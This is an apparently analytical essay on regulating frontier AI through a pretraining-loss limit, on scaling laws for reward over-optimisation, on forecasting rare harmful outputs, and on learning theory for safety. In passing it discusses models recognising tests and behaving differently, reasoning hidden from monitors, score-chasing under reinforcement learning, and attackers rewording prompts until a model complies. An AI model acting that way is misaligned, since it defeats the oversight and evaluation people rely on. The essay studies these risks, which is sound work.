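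As Ivanov says, the estimate is useful but may not apply to the leading companies. None of these developers was working under a limit. If companies could no longer make progress through pretraining, they would move more money and researchers into post-training, which could then improve faster than it did in his data. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

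Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the loss. A limit on loss would tempt developers to make a model look worse than it is, whereas ordinary benchmarks tempt them to make it look better. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to some tokens in the test text, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might find it harder to judge a company that switched to a different training objective or an odd tokeniser for its own reasons. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden.

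They also worry that researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit holds, so that a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, but they support Pachocki's proposal as it stands because they think that a delay is worth having and that developers could improve an imperfect standard later. Ajeya Cotra of METR also supports the proposal and calls loss a natural measure to build limits around.

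A limit on pretraining loss is appealing partly because it accounts for better training methods as well as larger computers. A limit on compute alone would miss methods that lower the loss without using more compute. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, and many used far less.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier than pretraining. Badly designed tasks can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong aims. He points to Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which fall as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because it comes from four models that may differ in other ways, and Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when they are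 being tested. In Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, larger models became more severely misaligned.

Another argument for limiting pretraining in particular concerns safety. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Reinforcement learning that improves written reasoning at least leaves some text to inspect. The choice between pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on whether hidden reasoning or badly designed rewards are more dangerous, which neither Pachocki nor Kaplan has measured. Kaplan thinks developers can still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with tests, if they strengthen the monitoring models in step with the models being monitored.

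Kaplan proposes combining several measures instead of setting a single limit on loss. Companies would track the abilities of finished models, test whether a model can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research. They would also have outside auditors on site and wait a while before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. These checks are closer to the behaviour people worry about, but most require a model that already exists. A company can forecast loss before a training run begins, so it can decide not to start the run.

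## Whether measured regularities can replace a theory in safety analysis

A limit on pretraining loss could work even if nobody could explain why loss falls with scale. Someone might go further and argue that safety analysis as a whole can do without an explanation:

1. The law that researchers have measured will hold for the next system.
2. The quantity it predicts determines whatever safety depends on.
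3. What testers observe carries over to use.
4. So nobody needs a theory of generalisation to judge whether a system is safe.

### How well the premises hold up

The record on loss supports the first premise. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But a straight curve may give no sign that it is about to bend. The mathematician Daniel Murfet argues that a theory could show which features of intelligent systems arise for fundamental reasons, and so should persist at larger scales. If the features that matter for alignment are not of this kind, developers have to keep relying on luck as systems grow.

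A defender can answer that developers don't have to extrapolate very far. They could train a model with three times the compute, check the forecast, refit the curve and repeat. This is sensible for loss, where a missed forecast mostly costs money. It is less reassuring for a dangerous ability, because the first model to depart from the trend may already have that ability.

The second premise fails if the quantity is loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that loss was predictable while particular abilities were not. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was correct 80% of the time. The paper compares this to weather, where a season's average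 is easier to predict than a particular day.

All-or-nothing scoring again explains part of the jump. If the digits of a four-digit answer are independent, the three scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 32%, 53% and 95%. But a better metric doesn't help with abilities that nobody thought to measure. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss anything with the right inputs.

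The natural reply is to fit scaling laws to the safety quantities themselves, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions, instead of using loss as a stand-in. This is the most promising version of the empirical programme, and it makes the second premise defensible for any danger that somebody can name and measure.

Language modelling gives the third premise some support, because loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with loss on the training source. But the CoinRun player ignored the coin once it was moved, and the fine-tuned models looked safe until a question resembled their training data. Generalisation bounds don't help, because they assume that new data come from the same source as the training data.

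Developers can narrow the gap by testing on real queries from a small trial release and continuing to measure afterwards. This should work fairly well for ordinary users whose habits change slowly, but less well for attackers, who change their prompts when the old ones fail, and for agents doing jobs that nobody has given an AI system before. Testing before release can't establish the third premise by itself, because data from use don't exist until use begins.

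### Laws for reward over-optimisation

One of the first scaling laws for a quantity relevant to safety concerns training on human preferences. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is imperfect, so too much of this training produces answers that score well but people like less. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

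Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score rises and falls. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

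They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is how far the optimised model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, the gold score R, relative to the starting model, followed

R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β). With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score changes like this:

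| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at about 150 answers. Beyond it, the proxy's favourite gets worse by the gold model's standard.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, before testing it up to n = 60,000, so they were making an advance prediction. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which let the researchers predict the peak score for different sizes. The form of the reinforcement learning law seems to hold more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a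 quadratic curve.

The law's constants describe an average over one mixture of prompts, so they give no assurance about other kinds of prompts, where the proxy may be much worse. The gold model was also a fixed program that labelled every pair consistently, which people don't do. Gao and colleagues warned that the law might break down once models became capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Their own models were not that capable, but the warning has become more relevant, since Kaplan now reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

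Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied part of an explanation. Suppose the true quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is then roughly σ·√(2 ln m) above the average. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and the data reveal nothing about the others. However cleverly someone uses the comparisons, the gain is therefore limited to

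gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, the limit grows as √K, which is how the gold score first rose in the 2022 experiments. Once K exceeds the other term, further optimisation has nothing left to find. With 300,000 comparisons this happens at about 13 nats if p is 1, and at about 9 nats if p is 0.01.

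Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. Plain ln M fit almost as well in the main experiment, explaining 99.0% against 99.2%, and very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The results are therefore stronger evidence that extra comparisons bring small gains than that the square root is right.

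The theory also explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it then falls. With the ideal proxy used in the proof, too much optimisation is useless rather than harmful. The proof assumes that the answers suitable for a new prompt are a random selection, independent of the preference data. An attacker who looks for prompts that the data doesn't cover would violate that assumption. Human preferences and full policy training have not yet been tried.

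### Forecasting rare behaviours from small tests

A company may test a model on thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the danger of the rarest queries from a small test in which nothing went wrong.

They start from the fact that a model's output is partly random, so every query has some probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if the model refuses nearly every time. For each test query they calculate a score,

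ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries with a score above ψ, written S(ψ), has a simple form in the upper tail:

ln S(ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b,

with a negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The worst of n queries should lie near the point where S is 1/n, so its score is about −(ln n + b)/a. Converting the score back into a probability gives a power law,

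−ln p = c·n^(1/a), with c = e^(b/a).

Here is an invented case in which a test of 1,000 queries suggests a one-in-a-million chance for the worst query in a hundred, and one in ten thousand for the worst in a thousand. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by two thirds:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
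| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% |

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

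The probability of a single fixed answer is a crude measure of danger. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives any harmful answer. The method adjusts the model's internal activations to make such answers common, samples from the adjusted model, and corrects for the adjustment. An answer that the adjusted model gives a thousand times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in ten thousand.

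Testing a model once per query reveals little about how it will behave. In one study, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when judged only by its single most likely answer to each. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Harmless rewording mattered just as much. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% when another model rephrased the request.

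Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst case among unseen queries. However, they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests into a test set and a deployment set. Nearly every request had versions in both, so the forecast covered new wordings of known requests.

All of these forecasts need the test queries and the later queries to come from the same source, as Jones and colleagues say of their own. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that even this isn't enough. For real prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested, although the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection. In one example the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

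The forecast's error has three parts. The first is noise from having few high scores, which tends to make the forecast too high. The second arises if the tail isn't straight, and can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when a rare kind of query is missing from the test, and makes the forecast too low. In an artificial password-extraction game, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

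Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks rarer. However, they tried it only on models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

### The case for theory

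Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares today's AI with steam engines in the early 1800s. Engineers had found by trial and error that higher pressures and temperatures made engines more efficient, but thermodynamics did not yet exist. After a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people, a parliamentary committee investigated and recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Hoogland sees scaling laws as the same kind of early, half-theoretical knowledge, and compares testing AI for dangerous abilities to pressure-testing boilers.

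The story also supports the empirical side. None of the committee's advice required thermodynamics, and a safety valve works whether or not its maker knows what heat is. But the committee knew what to measure, since a boiler bursts when the pressure exceeds what the metal can bear. Nobody knows of a comparable measurement for an AI system. Murfet suggests that engineers can build trains without thermodynamics but probably not rockets. No analogy can show whether AI is more like a train or a rocket.

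*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that training data shape the structures inside a model, and that these structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. Most alignment methods change the training data or their equivalent, so developers program the model indirectly, without knowing how a change in the data will affect its behaviour. The paper also attributes underspecification to differences in internal structure.

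Their main tool is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings and favours those that fit n examples well. How much belief a region of settings receives depends on its free energy,

F ≈ n·L + λ·ln n,

and lower is better. L is the loss at the best point in the region. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity through volume: the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks as ε^λ. If the loss depends on one parameter as w², that volume is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. If it depends on w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ = 1/4. Simpler solutions have broader valleys and a lower λ.

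Suppose the behaviour that developers want fits the data better than a crude shortcut by 0.001 nats per example, but its λ is higher by 10. The shortcut is favoured while 0.001·n is less than 10·ln n, which holds up to about 117,000 examples. A learner can therefore prefer the shortcut even though the intended behaviour would be favoured with enough data. If the two fit equally well, as with the two ways of judging bets on the gamblers' forum, the first term cancels and the behaviour with the lower λ is favoured at any n. So we can at least use the theory to analyse underspecification, which we can't do with a loss curve.

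There is some evidence that real training behaves similarly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a low λ and later moved to one with a higher λ that memorised the training tasks.

The main objection is that the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner with a lot of data, while developers train large models with gradient descent. Hoogland admits the gap and treats the theory as a source of predictions to check in real networks. Murfet writes that it isn't yet a theory of deep learning and that fundamental obstacles may remain. None of them reports using the theory to predict, before training, which of two behaviours a large language model would adopt.

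Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts even further from current systems. It aims to define mathematically what a capable and aligned agent is, and to prove regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew its environment from the start. Irreversible mistakes are one obstacle. If one of two commands erases a company's only backup and nothing indicates which, the agent can't safely find out by trying them, and no learning method does well in both cases. One of Kosoy's answers is an agent that can defer to a human adviser when it is unsure. Kosoy takes the third premise seriously, since the agenda is about what an agent can guarantee in a world it doesn't fully understand. But the theorems are about idealised agents, and it is unclear what they imply for a transformer.

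Theory can also be used to argue that prediction is hopeless, as Spelda and Stritecky (2025) do with mistake bounds in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*. A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner can make when it answers yes or no to one item after another and is told the right answer each time. If one of 1,024 rules is correct, the learner can give the answer that most of the remaining rules give. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. The Littlestone dimension of a set of rules is the lowest mistake bound that any learner can guarantee for that set.

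Spelda and Stritecky treat each safe response as a rule about which tokens belong in it, and count the model's departures from the safest response as mistakes. Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved, under an assumption about computational hardness, that no fast algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can predict in reasonable time how many mistakes a model will make, though they see an upside in this because attackers can't predict it either.

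The theorem rules out only a fast method that works for every set of rules, so a particular set of safe responses might still be easy to learn. It also concerns the best learner's worst case, whereas a company mostly wants to know how often its own model fails on realistic requests, which it can estimate by sampling. Attackers don't need a mistake bound either, because they can keep rewording a request until the model complies.

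Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding safety requires may be unattainable, but they think the structure researchers have already found inside language models is a reason to pursue it.

### A regularity with a known limit

An analyst without a full theory could still rely on a measured law if they could explain what would make it fail and check for those conditions in advance.

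The limit has to come from something other than the curve. In the work by Aouad and colleagues, for example, the number of comparisons gives a rough stopping point before optimisation begins. If the gold score kept rising well past that point, their explanation would have failed, and people would know not to trust it elsewhere.

What tests can show about rare behaviours is limited partly by sample size. If a kind of request is missing from 1,000 independent test queries, it could still make up as much as 0.3% of traffic, at 95% confidence. A forecast based on those queries is reliable only if requests this rare aren't unusually dangerous.

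Testers can search for such requests, but they will only find the kinds they think of. A theory could help without explaining all of deep learning. It would only need to show which inputs a model handles by the same internal process, so that tests on some of them would be evidence about the rest.

Deliberate manipulation by the model needs a separate condition. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each, even a perfectly representative sample of queries gives the wrong answer. Someone would have to establish independently that the model can't tell the two apart, or that it behaves the same way when it can. Until then, it would be unwise to use a forecast from tests to decide how much access the model gets.
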